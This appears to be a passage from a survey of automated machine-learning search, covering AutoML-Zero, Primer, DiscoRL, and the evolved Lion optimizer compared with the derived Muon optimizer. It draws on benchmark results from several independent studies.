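If hand-designed spaces explain most of what architecture search achieved, a fairer test of search would start from a space with almost no machine learning in it. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) ran that test by searching for whole learning algorithms made of basic mathematics, without assuming a neural network or a training rule. Real, Liang and their two colleagues had previously worked on AmoebaNet or the Evolved Transformer, where the search rearranged parts that people had already invented.

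### Programs made of arithmetic

A candidate in AutoML-Zero is a short program with three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn. They share a small memory of numbered scalars (s0, s1, ...), vectors (v0, v1, ...) and matrices (m0, m1, ...). The evaluator sets the memory to zero and runs Setup once. For each training example, it writes the input into v0, runs Predict, and reads the prediction from s1. It then writes the correct answer into s0 and runs Learn. After training, it runs only Predict on new examples and scores the results.

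Linear regression trained by gradient descent fits into six lines:

```
Setup:    s3 = 0.01
Predict:  s1 = dot(v1, v0)
Learn:    s2 = s0 - s1
          s2 = s3 * s2
          v2 = s2 * v0
          v1 = v1 + v2
```

Here v1 holds the weights. Learn computes the error, scales it by the learning rate, multiplies it by the input and adds the result to the weights. But the frame does not require Learn to reduce an error, or even to do anything.

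Real and colleagues allowed 65 operations, which they chose by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. They left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. But the list still includes a maximum function, which becomes ReLU when one argument is zero, and a step function, which is ReLU's derivative.

The search used the same ageing evolution as AmoebaNet and started from populations of empty programs. To make a child, it copied a good program and usually changed it in one of three ways: inserting or removing an instruction, replacing every instruction in one function with random ones, or changing one argument of one instruction. In the main experiment, Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations, so there are about 10³⁵ possible sequences of twenty operations, before counting the choice of memory addresses.

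Searching a space this large is only practical if each test takes very little computation. In the proxy tasks, a program had to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart, such as cats and trucks, after a random matrix had compressed each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. Many mutations don't affect how a program behaves, so the evaluator first ran each program for ten training and ten validation steps and looked up the twenty predictions in a cache. If they matched those of an earlier program, it reused the old score, which made the search four times as fast. The evaluator also stopped weak candidates early, which sped up the search by another factor of about five.

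Each processor core could then try 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, so 10,000 cores running for five days would try between 9 and 43 trillion, counting duplicates and programs stopped early. This is a rough upper range because larger tasks take longer. For comparison, NASNet and AmoebaNet each tried 20,000 candidates.

### How rare a working algorithm is

To measure how hard the space is to search, Real and colleagues sampled programs at random and counted how many matched a hand-designed reference. One program in 10⁷ did for linear regression, and around one in 10¹² did for the hardest of the four simple regression problems they compared. Successful programs would be even rarer in the full space, because the team had allowed only the operations each solution needs and fixed each function at the length of a known solution.

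Random sampling could still solve such problems. At 10,000 programs per second on each of 10,000 cores, a one-in-10¹² program turns up in about three hours. But random sampling found nothing on data that needed a small neural network.

AutoML-Zero's evolutionary search did find a working program. On linear regression it was only five times as efficient as random sampling, but its lead grew as solutions became rarer, probably because evolution can accumulate improvements one at a time. Suppose a program needs two separate changes, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Random sampling has to get both in the same draw, which takes about 10¹² attempts. If the first change already raises the score, evolution can keep it and look for the second, which takes about two million attempts in total. Evolution has this advantage only when a partial solution scores better than none. AutoML-Zero's programs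 have no loops or function calls, so to build a deeper network, the search would have to discover each layer separately.

The experiments also allow an unusually direct comparison of better ideas with more trials. In a simplified version of the search, basic evolution reached an average accuracy of 70.0% on 10 cores and 70.3% on 1,000. Real and colleagues then added four improvements: exchanging programs between cores, detecting duplicates, running half of the search on handwritten digits, and stopping weak candidates early. With these, the search reached 70.5% on 10 cores, slightly more than basic evolution reached on 1,000. On 1,000 cores it reached 73.8%, and 53% of its runs beat a plain neural network, while none of the basic runs did.

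So the four ideas, all of which came from people, helped more than a hundredfold increase in trials would have, and they helped even more on the larger machine. The bell-curve model would not have predicted this, because it assumes that an idea adds a fixed amount. An idea that lets a search build on its own results can make every further trial more useful.

### What emerged, and which of it was new

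AutoML-Zero's best-known result is a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change. Three conditions made the search easier. A random two-layer network had labelled the data, the search could use only the fourteen operations needed to run and train such a network, and the number of instructions was fixed.

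The number of tasks determined whether the evolved programs memorized or learned. With a single task, the search found a program with the right network and the right weights written into it as constants. With as many as 100 tasks, each needing different weights, constants no longer worked, and the surviving programs could learn. The rediscovered training rule differs from the textbook one in the second layer, where the correct weight change is proportional to how active each unit was, but the evolved code only checks whether the unit was active.

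The main experiment removed these hints, using the long list of operations, real images and empty starting programs. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. On full-size images, the best program distinguished two classes with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear model, after all three received the same amount of tuning. It also beat both on three other image datasets.

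This program computes aᵀWb, where a is the input plus random noise, b is the input minus the same noise, and W is a matrix of weights. It multiplies input values together instead of passing them through layers. The Learn function calculates the correct gradient for W and rescales it to length one, so only its direction matters. Predictions on new data use the sum of all the weight matrices from training, which gives the same classifications as their average. Removing this sum lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, more than removing any other part did.

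The use of the sum depends on a quirk of the evaluator, which alternates Predict and Learn during training but never runs Learn during validation. At the end of Predict, the program replaces the current weights with the sum, and at the start of Learn it puts the earlier weights back. The swap therefore has no effect during training, but during validation the summed weights stay in place. This setup let the program treat training and testing differently, though nobody had written a rule for doing so.

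Researchers already knew all of these techniques. Averaged weights go back at least to the averaged perceptron of 2002, and normalized gradients, noise and multiplicative interactions had long been in use. The search also arrived at known techniques when the team started it from the working neural network and changed the task. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known remedy for scarce data, while none of 30 control runs with more data did. When training had to be short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 controls.

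The closest result to a novelty came from tasks with ten classes. In 24 of 30 runs, and in none of the controls, the evolved program calculated its learning rate from the average of its own weights. Real and colleagues did not know why. A surprise like this could lead to an insight, but it was not yet one by this report's definition.

Rediscovery still shows that mutation and selection can reach these methods from an empty program, so they don't strictly require someone to understand them first. But the people who ran the search supplied the operations, the split between predicting and learning, the labelled tasks, and the practice of handling one example at a time. That last choice ruled out batch normalization, a common technique that compares examples within a group. The search couldn't reach convolution either.

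The researchers also had to repair some of the evolved programs. Some set the learning rate to the length of a vector, which happened to be about right on the small proxy tasks but was far off on full-size images. The researchers had to read the code to recognize these coincidences, replace the lines with constants, and tune the constants.

### Starting from the transformer

AutoML-Zero spent most of its search rediscovering what researchers already knew. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) kept the low-level operations but started the search from a working transformer. Each candidate was a program for one transformer block, built from 39 primitives such as addition, maximum, matrix multiplication and several sizes of convolution. Attention was not a primitive, but a program could build it from the others.

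The search had to start from the transformer because 78% of random programs of the same length in this space became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, whereas nearly everything in the DARTS space worked. The team divided the transformer into familiar subprograms, including one each for attention, ReLU and normalization, and let the search insert, delete, swap and alter instructions in any of them.

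Each candidate trained on short news sentences and was scored by its perplexity after a fixed amount of training time. A change that doubled the time per step could still win if it cut the number of steps needed to a third. The search targeted performance after a full day's training on one chip, but to save compute it trained candidates for at most seven hours and dropped the weaker half at each of four checkpoints. The average test took 1.1 hours, and testing about 25,000 candidates took 1,146 chip-days.

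Two of the changes in the winning program accounted for most of its advantage. The first replaces ReLU with its square, max(0, x)². The second is in attention, where each position in the text computes three vectors: a query, a key that other positions' queries are compared with, and a value to pass on. Primer smooths each of these over neighbouring positions. A number x in one of the vectors at position t becomes

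w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ₋₂,

with separate learned weights w for each number in the vector. This is a *depthwise convolution*, and it lets attention compare short runs of text instead of single positions.

Primer, the winning model, also contained many changes of little or no value. Multiplying intermediate values by −1.12 had no effect, and sharing weights between queries and keys generally made the model worse. Widening the middle of each block helped a lot at 35 million parameters but much less in larger models, so the benefit was an artifact of the proxy task. To find which changes mattered, So and colleagues added each one alone to a plain transformer and removed each one alone from Primer, in two separate codebases. A transformer with only the two useful changes did about as well as Primer.

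The savings transferred, which is rare in this history. At 537 million parameters, Primer reached the final quality of Google's original T5 architecture with 4.2 times less compute. The saving was a factor of two against a stronger baseline that So and colleagues built from the best hand-made improvements. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer used a third of the compute to match an ordinary transformer in perplexity and on 27 language tasks.

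These factors depend on how the comparison is set up. At a fixed model size, both learning curves flatten, so the weaker model needs ever more training to catch up and the apparent saving grows. As So and colleagues point out, anyone could inflate the number by overtraining the baseline. A better measure lets model size grow with the compute c. The loss then follows roughly a·c⁻ᵏ, where a and k are constants, and the curves for the two architectures are parallel on a logarithmic plot, so Primer needs a constant fraction of the baseline's compute at every level of quality. In models that use an encoder to read the text first and are trained to fill in missing words, Primer's changes did no better than the strengthened baseline.

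The team calculated that a single 1.9-billion-parameter training run saved more than nine times the compute used in the search. Others also made some use of the changes. For example, NVIDIA used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models in 2024.

It is debatable whether any of this was a conceptual step. Squaring and depthwise convolution were both in the list of primitives, and inserting a single operation into the starting program produces squared ReLU. Other researchers had studied powers of ReLU, and some transformers already used convolutions, though apparently not in this place. Afterwards, So and colleagues also explained why squaring might work. Popular gated activations, which already worked, multiply two different projections of the same input, and one of these activations reduces to squared ReLU when the two projections are identical.

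A person could have tried this change in an afternoon. The search tested thousands of changes that nobody had much reason to expect would help, and doing so produced a twofold improvement. This is probably the clearest success for refinement in this period.

### A learned rule for learning from rewards

DiscoRL comes from reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from rewards. An update rule determines how the agent's network changes with experience. In DQN, a standard hand-designed rule, the network predicts how much future reward each action will bring. The target for that prediction is

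the reward just received + 0.99 × the highest predicted value in the next situation.

A *value function* predicts future reward, and *bootstrapping* corrects a prediction with a later prediction instead of waiting for the game to end. Researchers took years to develop both ideas, and it was unclear whether a search could find alternatives to them.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that learned a rule for both what an agent should predict and how it should use the predictions. The program developed its own substitute for value functions and its own form of bootstrapping. It trained only on toy environments, yet agents using the rule learned to play Atari games to some degree. They didn't rival the best hand-designed methods.

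*DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a much larger version. The update rule is itself a neural network, called the *meta-network*. It takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent then adjusts its network towards those targets. Besides the usual predictions, each agent produces outputs with no assigned meaning.

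The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. Hundreds of agents learn from it in parallel, each in its own environment. The program measures how well they perform after their updates, then works backwards through those updates to calculate how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have affected the rewards. It adjusts the weights to increase the rewards and repeats the process. When discovery ends, the meta-network stays fixed and can train new agents from scratch.

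DiscoRL is search in a looser sense than the earlier cases, because it changes its rule continuously instead of sampling and ranking a list of candidates. One round of experience shows which way to adjust every weight in the rule, whereas a test in AutoML-Zero shows only whether a mutation helped.

The extra outputs acquire meaning because the meta-network sets their targets and reads the outputs when it sets later targets. If tracking some quantity helps agents learn faster, the process reinforces outputs that track it. When the researchers examined the finished rule, they found that the outputs carried information about what would happen a moderate time ahead, such as whether an unusually large reward was coming or how undecided the agent would be between its actions.

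The team discovered the first rule, Disco57, on the 57 standard Atari games, where it outperformed earlier rules. It also did well on two collections not used to discover it: ProcGen, whose levels are randomly generated, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. The team then added both collections to the training set and discovered a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on a survival game (Crafter), a dungeon game (NetHack) and a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban). Across the benchmarks, the results were competitive with the best methods or better. The rules improved as the team increased the number and variety of training environments, and they worked for agents much larger than those used in discovery.

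Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in total.

### Whether DiscoRL goes beyond refinement

DiscoRL is the best candidate so far for a counterexample to the view that search only refines existing ideas. Its agents learned to predict their own uncertainty about which action to take, though nobody had specified that target. Choosing what an agent should predict is a conceptual problem in reinforcement learning, and the best-known answer is the value function. The search found a different answer, and the resulting rule worked in games it had not been trained on.

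The refinement claim is still literally true, because people supplied the formulation. They decided that a rule should set targets for predictions, that agents should have spare outputs, and that the rule should be judged by later rewards. Leaving the meaning of those outputs undefined was itself a good conceptual step. But a search inside a human formulation is not limited to variations on concepts that people already use, as those who make the claim often assume. It can find a new concept if the formulation leaves room for one.

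The rule is also a large set of numbers rather than an explanation, and people had to probe it to learn what its predictions tracked. The numbers don't show where the rule will work, so researchers must test it in each new setting. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises one such setting, cooperative games, where both agents are learning and each one's updates change the problem the other faces.

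In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained far smaller agents on six human-designed tasks, using the released Disco103 rule and DQN. DQN had the higher average score on four tasks, including Breakout (9.2 to 1.6) and a simulated lunar landing (188 to 94). Disco103 won clearly on Qbert, 874 to 409, and narrowly on Seaquest. These agents read the console's memory instead of the screen and trained for much less time than DiscoRL's own, so the result does not contradict the published benchmarks. It suggests that Disco103's advantage depends on training conditions similar to those in which the rule was discovered.

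Gaspard's main experiment removed one more human contribution by replacing human-designed games with sixteen random neural networks, each of which took in an action and returned a new state and a reward. A rule discovered on these random games beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested. Six of the 26 were designed by humans, and the rule scored below DQN on all six. On four random games it had not trained on, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN.

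This was a single run with about 1/150 of Disco57's experience, so it is weak evidence of what random games could do at a much larger scale. The games also still relied on human design. Half of each reward came from agreeing with a hidden strategy, which guaranteed a usable signal, and Gaspard kept only games on which an algorithm related to DQN could learn something.

### How much was given and how much was found

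| | AutoML-Zero | Primer | DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied by people | 65 operations, three functions, small image tasks | A working transformer, 39 primitives, a text benchmark | The form of the rule, spare outputs, up to 103 environments |
| Left to the search | The whole learning algorithm | Changes to one block | All weights of the rule, and what the spare outputs mean |
| Compute | Up to 10,000 ordinary cores for about 5 days | 1,146 TPUv2 chip-days | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours (Disco103) |
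| Result | Beat a two-layer network by 1.8 points | Halved the compute of the strongest hand-made baseline at 537 million parameters | Matched or beat leading hand-designed rules |
| New to the field | Almost nothing | Known operations in new places | What the agents predict |

Searches with more freedom did not find more novel techniques. AutoML-Zero had the most basic search space and mostly found techniques that were years or decades old, because a search that starts from nothing has to rediscover what the field already knows before it can add to it. Primer avoided this by starting from the transformer, and its first useful variant differed from the transformer by one instruction.

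DiscoRL also relied heavily on human design, but of a different kind. It fixed how the parts of a learning rule connect and left their content to be learned by gradient descent. Mutation alone probably could not have found a rule that large at any budget. Inventing a better search method therefore produced much of the gain that might have been expected from a bigger budget, as it had with AutoML-Zero's four improvements.

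The three results also differ in what other researchers can do with them. Anyone can add Primer's two changes to a transformer in a few lines of code and see their effect. To use Disco103, researchers have to load a network someone else trained and trust it. AutoML-Zero's programs are short enough to read after cleanup. Some of the same researchers later applied that kind of search to the optimizer alone, which produced Lion.

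## Optimizers found by search and by derivation, 2017 to 2026

Optimizers offer the closest thing in machine learning to a fair comparison between search and insight. They all do the same job, so researchers can usually swap one for another without changing the rest of the training code. Since 2017, some researchers have looked for better optimizers by automatic search, and others have derived them mathematically. Nearly all of them have used AdamW as their baseline.

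### SGD with momentum, and AdamW

For each weight w in a network, training produces a gradient g, which measures how fast the loss would rise if w increased. The gradient comes from a small batch of examples, so it is noisy. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum therefore follows a running total of recent gradients, m:

```
m ← βm + g
w ← w − ηm
```

Here η is the learning rate, and β, usually 0.9, determines how slowly old gradients fade.

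Under this rule, a weight with large gradients moves a long way and a weight with tiny gradients hardly moves. AdamW evens this out by also averaging the squared gradients, in v:

```
m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)
```

√v is the typical size of recent gradients. If those gradients agree, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, and if they cancel out it is close to 0, whatever their scale. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, and λ controls its strength. (Real code also adds a tiny number to √v and corrects the first few averages.)

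### Searches over formulas and networks

In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Irwan Bello, Barret Zoph and two colleagues at Google used a trained controller, as in architecture search, to write update formulas. Each formula was a small tree with quantities such as the gradient g and its running average m at the leaves and mathematical functions at the internal nodes. The two best-known results, PowerSign and AddSign, move a weight faster when g and m have the same sign. PowerSign multiplies the gradient by e (about 2.72) if the signs agree and by 1/e if they disagree. AddSign multiplies it by 2 if they agree and by 0 if they disagree.

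Bello and colleagues reported gains on ImageNet and translation, but Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, tuned both rules for two vision transformers and found them 1.2 to 1.6 points less accurate than AdamW. They attribute the weakness of such searches partly to the search space. The quantities in the formulas were fixed, so the search could not change how m itself accumulates gradients.

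VeLO (2022), by Luke Metz and colleagues, is a neural network rather than a formula. It reads gradients and other training statistics and outputs the change to each weight, with no learning rate for the user to set. Google trained it on a wide variety of small training problems, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation. VeLO did well on many tasks like these, but poorly on models above about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent test by Fady Rezk and colleagues, found that VeLO still had a setting that needed tuning for each problem and that it reduced the training loss no faster than its competitors.

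### The search that found Lion

Chen and colleagues returned to searching over short programs, as in AutoML-Zero, but only for the optimizer. Each candidate is a function that takes a weight, its gradient, the learning rate and two memory variables, and returns the change to the weight and the updated memory variables. No candidate could use more memory than AdamW, which also needs two memory variables.

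The programs can use any of 45 common mathematical functions and can be any length. Good programs are very rare. Chen and colleagues sampled more than two million at random, and the best was far worse than AdamW.

They therefore started from a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW, and otherwise used much the same evolutionary search as AutoML-Zero. As a control, they ran a search that could change only AdamW's constants, and gave it four times as much computation. The full search clearly beat it, so the improvement did not come from tuning alone. The full search also beat a random search that was given four times as much computation.

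Before running a program, the system traced how its outputs depended on its inputs, without calculating any numbers. This exposed programs with errors and gave valid programs the same fingerprint if they did the same calculation. As in AutoML-Zero, the search reused the old score for any duplicate. By the end, it could do this for 89% of programs, which cut the computation about tenfold. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained models with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them.

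The trace also identified statements that had no effect on the output, which made up about 70% of the code by the end. Chen and colleagues left these in place during the search because a mutation changes only one statement, and a useful change may need two, the first of which does nothing by itself.

Each test trained a small model for at most 20 minutes on one chip. The five searches, plus a further round that started from the best program so far, took about 3,000 TPU-days in total. Training VeLO took roughly 40 times as many TPU-days, although on different chips.

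Chen and colleagues' target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy tasks used in the search, and the search often overfitted to the proxy tasks. Scores on them kept rising while scores on a task 500 times larger began to fall. The decline began 15% of the way through one run and 90% of the way through another. Runs that overfitted later tended to produce better programs. To choose among the programs, the researchers tested the promising ones on a task ten times larger than the proxy, then tested those that beat the baseline on one a hundred times larger, and so on.

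The program Chen and colleagues chose still needed editing by hand. They deleted a hyperbolic cosine whose result the next step overwrote. They also deleted an arcsine and a clipping step after checking that quality did not drop. Three other statements calculated a number's sign in a roundabout way, by squaring the number, taking the square root, and dividing the original number by the result.

The raw program also mixed the gradient into its memory twice, with the constants 0.899 and 1.109, which together amount to one running average that keeps 99.7% of its old value at each step. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives 99%. This shortened the optimizer's memory from roughly 330 steps to 100, so one of Lion's two main constants comes partly from a human choice.

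The result was Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum":

```
c ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)
m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g
```

Lion's defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Apart from weight decay, each step moves every weight by exactly the learning rate, η. Lion stores one running average, while AdamW stores two.

### One step of Lion

Suppose a weight of 0.5 has recently had small positive gradients, so that m = 0.02, and then an unusual batch gives g = −0.30. Lion calculates

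c = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.30) = −0.012.

The sign is −1. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, the weight changes by −0.0001 × (−1 + 0.05), which raises it to 0.500095. The stored average becomes 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × (−0.30) = 0.0168, which is still positive. If the next gradient is an ordinary 0.03, c = 0.018 and Lion lowers the weight again, so the unusual batch changes the direction for only one step.

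People had designed similar rules by hand. signSGD (2018) moves each weight according to the sign of the latest gradient, so it would change direction here too, but it would also do so for a mild gradient of −0.05, which would not change Lion's direction. Signum adds momentum to signSGD by using the sign of a single running average. With β = 0.9, the average becomes −0.012 after the unusual batch and −0.0078 after the ordinary one, so Signum moves the wrong way twice. With β = 0.99, the unusual batch doesn't change its direction, but Signum also responds slowly to a real change. Lion avoids this tradeoff by keeping a slow average and giving extra weight to the latest gradient when it computes each update.

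Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing it, which leaves a rule like Signum's. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for a small and a medium vision transformer.

| Optimizer | Origin | Small model | Medium model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Designed by people | 78.89% | 80.12% |
| PowerSign | Search, 2017 | 77.36% | 78.95% |
| AddSign | Search, 2017 | 77.37% | 78.50% |
| Sign of one average, β = 0.9 | Lion, simplified | 78.23% | 79.54% |
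| Sign of one average, β = 0.99 | Lion, simplified | 78.19% | 79.90% |
| Lion | Search, 2023 | 79.46% | 80.77% |

The sign rule performs worse than AdamW with a single average but better with Lion's scheme, so the search's contribution was Lion's way of handling momentum. NAdam, an optimizer from 2016, also gives extra weight to the latest gradient, but it does not set that weight separately from how fast the average changes.

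Lion's gains were largest in vision. A transformer trained with Lion on Google's internal image collection matched a larger one trained with AdamW, using a third of the computation. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the gain was only 0.11 points. In language modelling, Lion was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as AdamW on small datasets. But on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters had the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of AdamW. Chen and colleagues suggest that optimizers matter less when the data are plentiful and good. Google also used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

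Lion also works best with large batches because of its sign operation. Suppose nine examples each have a gradient of −0.1 for some weight and a tenth has +1.0. Their average is slightly positive, so a batch of ten moves the weight down. Ten separate updates, each using the sign of one gradient, would move it up nine times and down once. Averaging before taking the sign lets the sizes of the gradients affect the direction of the update. In a test on a vision transformer, AdamW did best with 256 images per batch and Lion with 4,096.

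### Choosing a norm

Sign updates discard the size of every gradient, which seems wasteful, so their success needed explaining. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) offered an explanation that also covers Adam and Shampoo, a more complicated optimizer. Jeremy Bernstein had earlier co-written the paper that introduced signSGD.

Their explanation starts from steepest descent, which picks the change Δw that minimizes

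g·Δw + (s/2)‖Δw‖².

The first term is the change in loss that the gradient predicts. That prediction is accurate only near the current weights, so the second term penalizes large steps, with strength s. The double bars denote a *norm*, a way of measuring size, and the best direction depends on the norm chosen.

For example, suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 0.1. If size means ordinary length, the best step of size 1 is (−0.999, −0.033), which barely changes the second weight. If size means the largest change to any single weight, moving the second weight as far as the first doesn't make the step any larger, so the best step is (−1, −1), a sign update. AdamW without its running averages does the same, because g/√(g²) is the sign of g. Apart from how they average gradients over time, Adam, signSGD and Lion therefore all use this second norm.

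The weights in a layer form a matrix W, which turns an input x into an output Wx, so the size that matters for a change in W is how much it can alter the output. This is measured by the *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. A sign update does not control the spectral norm well. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a matrix of plus and minus ones can have a spectral norm anywhere from about 32 to 1,000, depending on how the signs are arranged.

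Steepest descent under the spectral norm has an exact solution. Any matrix is a sum of parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its *singular value*. If the gradient matrix is UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, the best step is proportional to −UVᵀ. This keeps the directions and sets every singular value to one, an operation called *orthogonalization*. A pattern that is weak in the gradient then changes the layer as much as a dominant one.

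Bernstein and Newhouse show where this norm comes from in a simple case, a single linear layer with squared error. If the inputs have a standard length, the loss after an update is at most

the old loss + the change predicted by the gradient + ½ (inputs/outputs) × (spectral norm of the update)².

Minimizing this upper bound gives the orthogonalized update, though the derivation for deeper networks needs more mathematics. Bernstein and Newhouse also show that Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer designed from a different theory, produces −UVᵀ if it stops accumulating past gradients. A version of Shampoo had just won part of AlgoPerf, a 2024 competition for training algorithms.

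The same idea explains the sign in Lion and gives a reason to replace it. It also implies that different layers should use different norms. For example, an embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each word, does not stretch its input the way a hidden layer does, so it should have a different rule. But the theory explains little about running averages, whose exact role Bernstein and Newhouse leave open. It therefore accounts for Lion's use of the sign, which people already had, but not for the two-speed momentum that the search added.

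### Muon

Muon applies the idea almost directly. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced it for the weight matrices of hidden layers, and Bernstein and Newhouse were among the co-authors. For a gradient matrix G, it does the following:

```
M ← μM + G
O ← orthogonalize(M)
W ← W − ηO
```

Embeddings and output layers usually keep AdamW.

Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with the Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. In the simplest version, one divides the matrix by its overall size to get X and then repeats

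X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX.

Each round keeps the singular directions fixed and changes each singular value x to 1.5x − 0.5x³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Small values grow slowly because each round multiplies them by only about 1.5, so 0.01 reaches just 0.08 after five rounds. Muon adds a fifth-power term and uses the coefficients 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, which take 0.01 to 0.70 in five rounds. Larger values end up scattered around one instead of exactly at it, which seems to do no harm.

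Robert Gower and colleagues later improved these coefficients by deriving the best polynomial for each round, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). They called the method Polar Express, and Muon users have since adopted it.

Muon had its first success in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it made the record run 1.35 times as fast. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. *Gram Newton-Schulz* describes Muon as becoming the optimizer of choice for leading language models. PyTorch, the most widely used software library for deep learning, now includes Muon.

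### Independent comparisons

Inventors of new optimizers commonly claim that their methods train language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that much of the claimed speedup comes from badly tuned baselines. In one popular recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training twice as fast.

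Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer one setting at a time until no change helped, then used the pattern to predict good settings for the largest. They trained the models on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. They defined an optimizer's speed-up by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

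No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Lion was about as fast as AdamW, at most 5% slower, and fell further behind as models grew. Muon and the three other optimizers that treat weights as matrices (Soap, Kron and Scion) were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast, and its average score on downstream tests was 66.98, compared with 67.15 for AdamW. NAdamW, an older variant of AdamW that updates each weight separately, did about as well as Muon at that size.

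Using 10% more compute per step would cancel a speed-up of 1.1. Good implementations of Muon add less than that, but the margin is small. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their results to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at that size. Companies' adoption of Muon for much larger models is some evidence against this prediction, but it isn't a controlled experiment.

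Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ranked the optimizers differently. They trained about 2,900 models, with up to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. At the largest model size, two extensions of AdamW, AdEMAMix and MARS, outperformed Muon, though this result calls for some caution because Pagliardini had also designed AdEMAMix. Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens, as expected of a sign rule, but it improved greatly at 131,000 and was close behind the leaders at 262,000.

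Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size and tuning. The most heavily tuned experiments by Semenov and colleagues used batches of at most about 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. AdEMAMix and MARS reduce noise in the gradient, which helps more when batches are small. Results also depend on the details of each optimizer. Semenov and colleagues found that applying weight decay to all parameters improved Muon considerably, so a benchmark of the original version understates Muon's performance.

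AdEMAMix, the strongest method in one of the two benchmarks, also suggests that the search behind Lion found something useful. It was designed by hand, but like the part of Lion that the search contributed, it combines a long memory of past gradients with quick reactions to new ones. It does this by adding a second, much slower momentum to AdamW.

Muon's lead also depends on the length of training. Wen and colleagues found it best for models trained on one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes a similar pattern within a single run, where Muon progresses quickly at first and slows later. Lowering the learning rate over time helps with the slowdown but loses some of the early speed.

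Muon's performance is better established than the explanation for it. Under the norm-based theory, all the singular values of an update should be equal, but *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that updates with random or even inverted singular values work just as well. If this account is right, the theory led people to a good optimizer partly for the wrong reason.

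### The terms of the contest

The derived optimizer beat the one found by search on models below a billion parameters, with large batches and careful tuning. However, the ranking by Wen and colleagues follows the type of optimizer more closely than whether it was derived or found by search. Lion performed about as well as most hand-designed rules that update each weight separately, and the matrix methods all did better. Search was competitive with people at finding per-weight rules, but the larger gain came from people who moved to matrix methods.

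More trials would probably not have closed the gap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space lacked the functions needed to build methods like Shampoo, so it almost certainly excluded Muon as well. This limit is specific to their search space, and the contest does not show how the same search would do with matrix multiplication included. Shampoo appeared five years before Lion, so they could have included the right functions without knowing about Muon.

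Muon, too, came from both derivation and search. Competitors in the speedrun searched by hand, trying many modifications and keeping those that lowered the training time. Nobody has counted those trials or the years of theory that preceded them, so the human effort can't be compared with Lion's 3,000 TPU-days. The theory provided a reason to try orthogonalization and a way to do it that takes little compute.

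The two sides also had different goals. Chen and colleagues looked for one rule that worked on both images and text and used no more memory than AdamW. The speedrun rewarded fast training of one small language model, which is much closer to what the 2025 benchmarks measured. The benchmark *OmniOpt* (2026) also measures memory and time per step, so it is a fairer test of an optimizer as simple as Lion.

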